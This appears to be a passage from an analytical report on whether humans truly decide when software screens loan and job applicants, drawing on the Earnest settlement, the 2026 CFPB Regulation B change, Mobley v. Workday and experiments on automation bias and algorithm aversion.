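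Earnest's fixed rule was simpler. Until June 2023, it automatically refused any applicant who was neither a citizen nor the holder of a green card, which gives permanent residence in the United States. It refused these applicants before they could submit a full application, without assessing whether they could repay. Improving the model would not have helped them, because the model never scored them. Earnest might have argued that a borrower without permanent residence could leave the country and be hard to pursue. That is a reason to examine an applicant's prospects, but a weaker reason to refuse a doctor on a long visa without looking at her income.

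The state made nearly the opposite complaint about the underwriters, that they had too much freedom. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but until 2018, according to the state, underwriters could in practice override the model on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them, and nobody kept a regular record of the overrides. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, on the theory that certain careers lead to high incomes. A single adjustment could move an application above or below the threshold. The state said that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results, and that internal messages showed staff discussing individual underwriters' biases.

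The five-page list fits Wood and Rebera's argument that no formula can tell a wise person how to weigh the features of a case. But Earnest's applicants had no assurance that the underwriters were wise. The discount for lawyers also looks more like a crude forecast than a moral insight, and it favours people who already have advantages.

The three parts of the process also influenced one another. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed its later model, for new student loans, wholly or partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, an underwriter's preference for law firms in 2016 could have affected an applicant in 2019 whose file no underwriter opened. In her case, people rather than a machine would seem to have made the moral choice. Earnest's staff had made it about other people, without writing down their reasons, and the company then applied it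 to her.

Earnest's policy required a check that might have caught these problems. Its compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy. According to the state, the officer never received one. The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact or checked its underwriters' decisions for signs of discrimination. On the state's account, identifiable people chose to use the college default rate and the green card rule and could have chosen otherwise, which counts against the delegation claim. But it would be hard to show that they had considered how their choices would affect applicants.

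The settlement is meant to ensure that someone at Earnest questions its models and rules. The company must create an oversight team with a named chair, test its models and exclusion rules every year, and keep an inventory of both, including the threshold in each rule. It must also document underwriters' decisions for four years. It may no longer use the college default rate, a ranking of colleges or the green card rule. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) presents the case as mainly about AI, but much of the misconduct it lists consisted of people using their discretion.

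### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the rules that implement it.

Earnest's alleged failures show how this can go wrong. Employees who refused a loan by hand had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational factors that the models used, such as the college default rate. If the true reason wasn't there, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. When that happened, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without knowing how it had reached its result.

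Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant gets 580. She lost 40 points because of her college's default rate, 25 because of two missed payments and 5 because she recently changed jobs. An accurate notice would list the college and the missed payments. If the menu of reasons doesn't include the college, the employee may choose the missed payments and the new job. The applicant stays in the job for a year and recovers her 5 points, but the lender refuses her again at 585. She never learns that the lender judged her by her college, so she doesn't know to complain about it.

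The settlement requires Earnest to use interpretable models for underwriting and to be able to check the accuracy of every reason in every notice. This would help the applicant correct errors and challenge the use of particular facts, but it would not tell her why the lender requires 600 points. The notice explains how she fell short of that cut-off, but not the lender's judgement behind it about how many good borrowers it is willing to refuse.

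In Germany, the bankers whom Züger and colleagues interviewed thought that consumers knew too little about which criteria had decided their case, and many wanted more transparency. European judges have also considered the issue, including in a case about when a Schufa credit score itself counts as an automated decision.

### Discrimination without intent

An applicant who learns that her college counted against her may still want to know whether the lender was allowed to use it. In the United States, the answer changed in July 2026.

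Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, religion, national origin and other grounds. The Act clearly forbids a lender to refuse someone because she is Black. It is less clear about neutral rules that have a worse effect on Black applicants. The Supreme Court had accepted disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and a Senate report on the 1976 law said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. Regulators relied on the congressional reports when they added an "effects test" to Regulation B in 1977.

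The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes the regulation, removed the test. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), issued in April, states that ECOA does not authorise liability for disparate impact. The bureau argues that the statute never mentions such claims and lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination laws. The Court has never decided the question for ECOA. President Trump had also ordered federal agencies in 2025 to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, arguing that it conflicts with equal opportunity and merit. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged.

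The argument from the text is serious, since a committee's report is not a law. But the effects test stood in the regulation for almost fifty years, and Congress left it in place when it amended the Act in 1991 and when it transferred responsibility for the Act to the CFPB in 2010. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where it says the conservative majority may well agree with the bureau.

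Two lawsuits are challenging the CFPB's amendments to Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026. The alliance argues that the rule increases the risk from lenders' policies and algorithms. The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and it took effect on 21 July. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). According to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026), these plaintiffs also claim that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue the rule.

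Perera (2026) reported in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* that, on 12 November, the bureau was urging the Washington judge to uphold the rule and describing the challenge as largely a policy disagreement. The last written argument in that case is due on 12 January 2027, so lenders will finish 2026 under the revised regulation unless a court intervenes sooner. The bureau did not set out to change the duty to give specific reasons.

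Other laws still apply to some of the same conduct. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. States can also use their own laws, as Massachusetts did when it based its case against Earnest on the state's consumer protection act. Massachusetts argued partly that using the college default rate violated ECOA, an argument that would be harder to make under the new rule, but it separately alleged that the practice was unfair and deceptive.

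The change matters for the delegation claim because it alters what has to be proved about the people behind a model. Under the effects test, a lender whose model disadvantaged Black applicants could have to show a legitimate rationale for the input responsible, even if nobody had thought about race when choosing it. Under the CFPB's reading, a lender breaks the law if it chooses the college default rate in order to exclude Black applicants, but not if it never considers the effect. A plaintiff therefore has to prove what the people who built the model intended, which will be difficult if they built it years ago, worked for a supplier or, like Earnest's staff according to the state, didn't record the reasons for their choices.

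The effects test gave lenders a reason to test their models for inputs that predict little and exclude many people. A lender can drop such an input without treating any two applicants differently because of their race. Defenders of the new rule can argue that people should answer for what they meant to do. They are right that a lender afraid of unequal results might start adjusting its decisions by race, which would be unfair to other applicants.

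Even a victory for the plaintiffs might not help borrowers refused loans in the meantime. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* describes a provision of the Act that protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. A graduate refused in August 2026 because of her college's default rate might therefore have no claim under ECOA, even if she turned out to be right about the law.

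## What does hiring software decide before a recruiter looks?

Unlike a refused borrower in the United States, a rejected job applicant usually gets a short email without reasons, so she can't tell whether a recruiter read her application and disliked it or never opened it. The difference matters for the claim that a human decides, because recruiters can only judge the applications that reach them.

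### The hiring funnel

Recruiters call hiring a funnel because fewer people remain after each stage. It starts before anyone applies, when an employer buys an online advert and chooses an audience for it. The platform's software then selects who in that audience sees the advert, partly by predicting who will respond. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, found that Facebook showed job adverts to audiences skewed by sex and race even when the advertiser had targeted neither. People who don't apply because they never saw the advert won't appear in any later check of how the employer treated its applicants.

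People who do apply often face knockout questions, which end the application if they give the wrong answer. These work like a lender's exclusion rules. Asking whether applicants have a driving licence makes sense for a job delivering parcels. For an office job that involves one trip a month, the same question excludes people who can't drive because of epilepsy, and whoever wrote it may never have thought about them.

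Software then scores or ranks the remaining applications. For example, Candidate Skills Match, a tool from the American software company Workday, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Some employers add a recorded video interview or a chatbot interview, and software may score the answers. Finally, a recruiter draws up a shortlist for the hiring manager, which may be the first time a person compares one applicant with another.

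### A thousand applicants and thirty applications read

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter has time to read 30 applications. She starts at the top, invites six applicants to an interview and rejects the other 24. The employer has turned down 994 people, but the recruiter has judged only 24 of them. The other 970, almost 98 per cent of those turned down, were rejected because of their place on the list.

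If the recruiter decided that the 970 weren't worth her time, she was judging the ranking, and she would have decided the same whoever they were. If one of them had a gap in her employment because she spent two years caring for a dying parent, the recruiter had no chance to decide whether that excused it.

The ranking may still be very useful. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job well, a recruiter who read 30 applications at random would expect to find three of them. A good ranking might put 15 of them in the top 30. She would still miss the other 85, however carefully she read those 30 applications.

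The bank in the earlier loan example chose a cut-off of 0.80. Here the cut-off is wherever the recruiter stops reading, and how selective it is depends on how many people apply. A recruiter who reads 30 applications covers the top 10 per cent of 300 applicants, but only the top 3 per cent of 1,000. An applicant 5 per cent of the way down the list would be 15th in the first case and get read, but 50th in the second and be missed. Probably nobody has weighed the harm of missing her against the time it would take to read 20 more applications.

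The effect of a small score difference between groups also depends on how far down the list the recruiter reads. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are 40 or older, and the software scores them slightly lower on average, so that a randomly chosen younger applicant outscores a randomly chosen older one 57 per cent of the time. The table assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

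| How far the recruiter reads | Under 40 | 40 or older | Older applicants' rate divided by younger applicants' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 275 | 225 | 0.82 |
| Top 100 | 61 | 39 | 0.64 |
| Top 30 | 19 | 11 | 0.58 |

As a rule of thumb, American regulators have treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and New York City's audit law uses a similar ratio. The scores in this example would pass if the recruiter read half the list and fail badly if she read only the top 30. A vendor that tests its software for bias therefore needs to know how far down the list its customers read.

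Recruiters left applications unread long before software could rank them, often for worse reasons, such as when the application arrived. But that kind of bad luck varies between employers. If 100 employers each read a random 3 per cent of their applications, a candidate who applied to all of them would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.97 to the power of 100) of being read by none. If all 100 used the same software, and it always ranked her below the point where recruiters stop reading, none of them would read her application.

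### Recruiters and recommendations at Jobindex

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also works as a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. In 2023 the company added software that shows recruiters 100 recommended candidates at the start of each search. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses Jobindex's records to compare the software's choices with those of recruiters working alone and recruiters working with the software. It covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters skipped the recommendations for 21,695 of these jobs and looked at them for the other 37,070.

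Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a parity ratio:

ratio = (share of women's CVs selected) / (share of men's CVs selected).

Each share is a fraction of all the CVs online that month. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of selection, and a ratio below 1 means women had a lower chance. If the database held equal numbers of men and women, a ratio of 0.70 would mean that 70 women were selected for every 100 men.

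To measure the software alone, Kaya and Bogers took as many of its top candidates for each job as recruiters actually contacted. This approximates what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted the software's first choices automatically. The ratio among these candidates was 0.699. Among the people recruiters contacted, it was 0.813 when they ignored the software and searched by themselves, and 0.854 when they used it. The table shows separately the candidates recruiters took from the software's list and those they found by searching afterwards.

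| Candidates | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter skipped the software | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| Recruiter used the software | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 |
| Taken from the software's list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Found by searching afterwards | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |

In every row, the ratio rises as recruiters move from viewing candidates to contacting them. Kaya and Bogers infer that more deliberation produces fairer lists. Recruiters who worked from the software's list also chose a more balanced group than its top candidates. This is encouraging, because reviewers in experiments with deliberately biased recommendations have often followed them. But Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so it is hard to know why they chose as they did. They may have been trying to contact a more varied group, as Kaya and Bogers suggest, or just discarding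 unsuitable CVs that happened to belong to men.

Kaya and Bogers say the combination of recruiter and software is more than the sum of its parts. They think that seeing the recommendations first improved how recruiters searched afterwards, though they couldn't establish how. A simpler explanation is that the software's list contained a disproportionate number of men, so a larger share of the candidates left for recruiters to find were women. The 0.876 would then partly reflect the order in which recruiters worked.

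The 0.041 advantage of using the software over skipping it is also uncertain, because jobs weren't assigned at random. Recruiters chose when to use the software, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. (The text of the paper gives the advantage as 0.063, which is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813.) The software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters used it and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they skipped it. So the jobs where recruiters used the software would have produced more balanced lists even without any recruiter. That difference is about three-quarters as large as the one Kaya and Bogers found between the recruiters' results, so the mix of jobs may explain much of the apparent benefit.

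A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination either, because the comparison includes everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job. An agency with many vacancies for electricians will contact more men. But the mix of vacancies can't explain all of the imbalance. Kaya and Bogers also compared candidates within each of 87 job categories, and men were over-represented in about 85 per cent of them. These included childcare, where the ratio was 0.73 although most of the CVs were women's. Women were over-represented in some others, such as executive management, where the ratio was 1.39.

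The software's imbalance may have come from people. Jobindex trained it on whether candidates responded well or badly when a recruiter contacted them, and the company doesn't know whom its clients hire. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software learned from data from before September 2021, when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If they are right, hiding names and photographs from recruiters did not stop those details from affecting the recommendations. Jobindex did not retrain the software during the study.

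Kaya works for Jobindex, and Bogers had no access to the data. That is a reason for some caution, although the finding that the company's software does worse than its recruiters is unfavourable to the product. Kaya and Bogers inferred many candidates' gender from their first names, but the trends were the same when they used only self-reported gender.

Even the recruiters who worked "alone" depended on software. Across the whole study, recruiters viewed an average of about 106 CVs per job, out of more than 180,000. Those who skipped the recommendations found CVs through a search engine with keywords and filters, and the ratio among the CVs they viewed was already 0.687. A recruiter who searches for a job title makes a choice, probably without noticing, about everyone who describes the same work in other words. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7 per cent of the variation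 in gender balance. Kaya and Bogers suggest this may be because the recruiters all used the same search engine.

### When managers overrule a job test

Jobindex's recruiters seem to have improved the gender balance of the software's list, but the study can't show whether they found better workers. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied that question in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), using 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Each applicant completed an online test of skills and personality. An algorithm rated 48 per cent of them green (the best score), 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred.

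After adjusting for differences between locations and over time, Hoffman and colleagues estimated that workers hired with the test's help stayed in the job about 25 per cent longer. This mattered to the firms because they gave new workers several weeks of paid training, and half of all workers left within 99 days.

A manager made an exception if, for example, she hired a yellow applicant while a green one was not hired. Hoffman and colleagues counted every such pair and divided the total by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and a manager hires four greens and one yellow. She has hired the yellow applicant over six greens, which makes six exceptions. The most she could have made is 50, by hiring five yellows and no greens, so her exception rate is 6/50, or 12 per cent. The average rate across nearly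 3,700 groups of applicants was 22 per cent.

Managers might make exceptions because they know something the test doesn't, or because they have other preferences. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a manager values an applicant at

(1 − k)a + kb,

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and k is how much weight she gives to b. Suppose a green applicant has a = 10 and b = 0, while a yellow one has a = 7 but went to the manager's old school, so that b = 12. The manager prefers the yellow applicant if 7(1 − k) + 12k > 10(1 − k), which is true whenever k is above 0.2. A manager with k = 0 would make exceptions only when she had better information than the test, and her exceptions would improve the firm's hires.

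Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. They found no sign that the managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers, though they had output figures for only about a quarter of hired workers.

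Hoffman and colleagues could see whom a firm hired, but not whom it offered a job. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, they would wrongly count that hire as an exception. They tried to limit this problem by comparing managers at the same location and adjusting for the applicants' scores. The study also wasn't an experiment, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways.

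The omitted payoff problem from the bail studies arises here too, since the model treats everything in b as a bias or a mistake. A manager who hires a man with a yellow score because he has been out of work for a year would look the same in the model as one who hires her old schoolmates. The study shows that exceptions were bad for the firms on average. It doesn't rule out that some were good moral judgements, though nothing in the data suggests that managers used their freedom for charity.

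Those managers received a colour for each applicant and could still hire someone with a red score. A recruiter who stops after 30 applications can't make an exception for the applicant ranked 400th, even if that exception would have been right. Hoffman and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt managers' exceptions, but they don't cover applicants whom nobody considers.

Software can also collect information and leave the evaluation to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer and 17 per cent more likely to be in the job after 30 days. Given a choice, 78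 per cent picked the AI. The transcripts suggest that the AI's interviews drew out more information relevant to the job.

This is the best evidence that automating an early stage can help applicants. It is also much more consistent with the claim that a human decides than a ranked list is, because a person considered everyone who was interviewed. But someone still chose the topics the AI asked about. If the AI never asks why an applicant left her last job, the recruiter who reads the transcript may never learn that she left because a parent was sick.

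### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering how much of a hiring decision software makes. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use its software, that he was rejected every time, and that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Four other people over 40 joined him early in the case, each reporting hundreds of applications and almost no interviews. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

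Workday's main reply is that humans make the decisions. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the company said that "Workday's AI recruiting tools don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control of hiring. It also says that its technology considers only job qualifications, not race, age or disability, and that it tests its products rigorously.

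Judge Rita Lin first considered the reply in July 2024, when Workday asked her to dismiss the case. American employment law can apply to an employer's agent as well as to the employer. Workday argued that it only supplied a tool that applied its customers' criteria. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday did more than that, because his complaint described customers who had handed it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. On those allegations, the software was "participating in the decision-making process". She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue.

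In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective, a group open to people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI had not recommended. The standard at this stage is low, and the main effect of approval is that other applicants receive notice of the case. Workday objected that nobody could belong to such a group, because it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' chances of success in a role. Judge Lin pointed out that the company's website advertised AI-driven job recommendations, and that its skills tool labelled people from "strong" to "low". A person labelled "low" might count as someone the AI had declined to recommend, even if the software can't reject anyone by itself. She left the parties to work out whether "fair" or "good" would count too.

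Her order also describes the alleged injury as having to compete on unequal terms. If a biased score moved an applicant from 25th place to 60th on a ranked list, she has suffered that injury whether or not the recruiter would have liked her. Applicants can therefore ask the court to stop the practice without showing that they would have got the job, though they may have to prove more if they want money.

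In March 2026, Judge Lin held that the federal law on age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees (HR Dive). She also dismissed some claims but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. In May, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results in their work (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). One reason for this protection is that a company may not test for bias at all if it fears having to disclose bad results. But the protection also leaves applicants unable to check Workday's assurance against that data.

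The order of 22 June 2026 let the plaintiffs bring claims under California law because they alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Judge Lin held that under this law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. She also allowed a woman's disability claim, which HR Dive says is based on asthma and a history of cancer. The theory is that software can treat a gap in employment for medical leave as a proxy for illness. Judge Lin dismissed two new claims, one about Asian American applicants and one that treated Workday as an employer hiring its own staff, because she had not given permission to add them.

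In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* names the disputed tools as Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch. Spotlight assesses how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for new vacancies. The plaintiffs argue that the tools use the same screening logic across employers, so one trial could decide for all the applicants whether the tools discriminate.

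Workday opposed the motion on 10 November 2026 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports Workday's arguments that the plaintiffs have not shown it made hiring decisions for its customers, and that no common evidence could settle claims about millions of applications. Workday also says most customers have never used the skills-matching feature. Judge Lin is due to hold a hearing in March 2027.

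Workday is right that employers differ. A "low" label does no harm if a recruiter never turns the feature on, or reads every application anyway. But we can't tell what happened to the applicants from Workday's general statement that customers control hiring. In the example of 1,000 applications, the employer had complete control and could have read all of them, changed the order or switched the ranking off, but it turned down 970 people without considering them.

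The two sides could learn a lot from records of which applications recruiters opened. Jobindex has such records, and Kaya and Bogers used them to count the CVs its recruiters viewed. If employers opened "low" applications about as often as "strong" ones, Workday's reply would be convincing. If they hardly ever opened the "low" ones, the label would have ended many applications, even though recruiters were free to ignore it.

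### An age limit in the code

The case against iTutorGroup was much simpler. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued it in 2022, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The agency said more than 200 qualified applicants were rejected this way. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

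No recruiter judged those applicants either, but if the agency was right, a person still made the moral choice. Somebody decided that a woman was too old to teach at 55 and a man at 60, and the software applied the rule. The delegation claim is false of iTutorGroup for the same reason it was false of Earnest's rule about green cards.

Judge Lin made a similar distinction in *Mobley*, where she said that the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable as an employer's agent if the employer used it to sort applicants by age and refused to interview anyone above a certain age. She also excluded from the collective anyone screened only by criteria the employer had chosen itself. The plaintiffs' claim against Workday is different because it doesn't depend on anyone having entered an age limit. Software that compares applications with a firm's current staff could learn to prefer recent graduates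 even if the people who chose the training data never thought about age. It wouldn't need a date of birth, since the year of a degree or the length of a career roughly indicates someone's age.

A rule like the one alleged against iTutorGroup is also easier to catch than bias in a ranking. One applicant there applied twice, changing only her date of birth, and got an interview when she gave the later date. If software ranked the applicants, someone could remove her graduation year, rise from 400th place to 200th, and still receive the same rejection email.

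## Why do human reviewers follow bad advice and reject good advice?

A recruiter who opens an application can disagree with the software's ranking, just as a judge can disagree with a risk score. Court and company records show how often people disagree with the software, but rarely whether it was wrong. In an experiment, researchers can choose the advice, so they know its faults in advance.

Reviewers can accept incorrect advice or reject correct advice, and the same person can do both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who studied how tutors and novices use AI suggestions, call the first error over-reliance and the second under-reliance. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. A reviewer who overrides 20 of them at random will, on average, correct 4 mistakes and reverse 16 good recommendations, which leaves 68 right decisions. A reviewer who overrides only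 the 20 wrong ones will get all 100 right. Both override 20 per cent of the recommendations, so an employer that reports only that figure hasn't shown that its reviewers improve decisions.

### Teachers and a harsh machine

The usual explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. But people also follow bad advice from colleagues, so a test of automation bias has to keep the advice the same and change only its apparent source.

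Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. This mark was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for others, which had one correct answer and deserved 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI had proposed the mark. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

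| Proposed mark | Correct mark | Average error if a colleague proposed it | Average error if an AI proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label made teachers less willing to correct a harsh mark. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the label added 0.30 points to the error (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the source of their headline figure of 22 per cent. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. For lenient marks, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

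The teachers did badly even when no AI was involved. A teacher who changed nothing would have been wrong by 3 points. Those who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were still wrong by 1.38 points on average, even though they had the right answer in front of them. Most of the uncorrected error therefore had nothing to do with AI. People tend to start from whatever number they receive and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

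The errors on lenient marks were larger still, although some may not have been mistakes. At the end of the survey, teachers wrote about pupils who were ill or had learning difficulties, and one asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if the school held the child back. The exercise included no such stories, but a teacher used to considering pupils' circumstances might leave a failing pupil with a 5 out of mercy. The experiment would count this as an error, much as Hoffman and colleagues' model counted every exception a manager made as a bias or a mistake unless it was based on better information.

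In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that a strict AI is more persuasive because people read strictness as competence and don't give a lenient AI "the same benefit of the doubt". The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had marked the exercise, so they may have been justifying a mark they had already given. Goulas et al. also report that teachers rated an AI's ability below a colleague's whether it was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with deference to its competence.

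The teachers most inclined to leave a harsh AI mark unchanged were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap, but the results give no evidence that confidence with technology makes people better at checking AI.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

Distrust of algorithms, or algorithm aversion, leads reviewers to reject good advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early experiments, people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still did better than the available human. For example, an underwriter may remember for years that the software wrongly refused a surgeon a loan, but forget many of her own bad refusals.

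The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested how professionals respond to AI advice in hiring and lending. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), began with 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy acting as applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, which measured how well they worked. They also received 100 points from a lender, which the experiment turned into 300, and chose how many to give back, which measured how well they repaid. Unlike banks and employers, the researchers therefore had a record of how every applicant performed, including those nobody later chose.

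The researchers then trained two kinds of software to predict performance. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the main experiment, 706 human resources professionals and 705 banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The human resources professionals earned money for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved correctly, and the bankers earned the amount one of theirs had repaid. The researchers told everyone with an AI which kind it was. They warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and assured those with the fair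 AI that relying on it would not.

The team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the software recommended.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the recommended applicants | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
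| Hiring: correct sums by the chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the recommended applicants | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals without AI did about as well as random choice would have, and access to an AI did not improve their choices. Following the AI's advice would have earned them more, but they mostly didn't take it. The advice was probably better than it would be for new applicants, because the researchers had trained the AI on these same ones.

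Even when the AI gave its strongest recommendation, professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Choosing at random from each pair of applicants would match the AI's recommendation 50 per cent of the time.

Professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. If those who went against the generic AI had been acting on conscience, they should have followed the fair AI more. They also rated the two AIs as about equally fair, although the researchers had explained that one of them could discriminate. People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Asking reviewers whether they used their own judgement may therefore reveal very little, even if they answer honestly.

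The AIs did affect whom professionals chose. The group without AI chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 per cent of the time and an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 47 per cent of the time. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans even though the software ignored nationality. With the generic AI, professionals chose men and Germans more often.

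The JRC's two publications differ on how the generic AI affected gender bias. According to the conference paper, the bias against men turned into a bias against women. According to the report, gender discrimination shrank, and the reversal appeared among male professionals. Both publications show these shifts only in graphs, so their exact size is hard to state. The shift by nationality is less ambiguous. Together, the results suggest that the professionals picked up some of the generic AI's bias but followed its advice too little to benefit from its accuracy.

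Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That fits the low rate of agreement, but nobody told the professionals how their applicants had performed, so they never saw the software make a mistake. Some may have been indifferent or confused. They were choosing between strangers on a screen for a few euros, although more than half used decision-support software at work.

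### Does advice work better when it fits a prejudice?

Reviewers may also practise selective adherence, following advice that confirms what they already believe and ignoring advice that doesn't. This could explain both failures, since a prejudiced reviewer would accept bad advice that fits her prejudice and reject good advice that contradicts it.

Plain prejudice can look like selective adherence, in which advice has more influence when it fits a prejudice. Suppose a manager would choose the man in 60 per cent of evenly matched pairs without advice. A recommendation for the man raises this to 70 per cent, and a recommendation for the woman lowers it to 50 per cent. She then follows 70 per cent of the recommendations for men and 50 per cent of those for women, even though both kinds shift her choices by 10 percentage points. To show selective adherence, researchers have to compare the size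 of these shifts.

The JRC experiment gives mixed evidence on this. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But people's stated preferences predicted their choices about as strongly without an AI as with one, which matches the example of the manager. The generic AI's preference for men also influenced male professionals more than female ones, which suggests some real selectivity.

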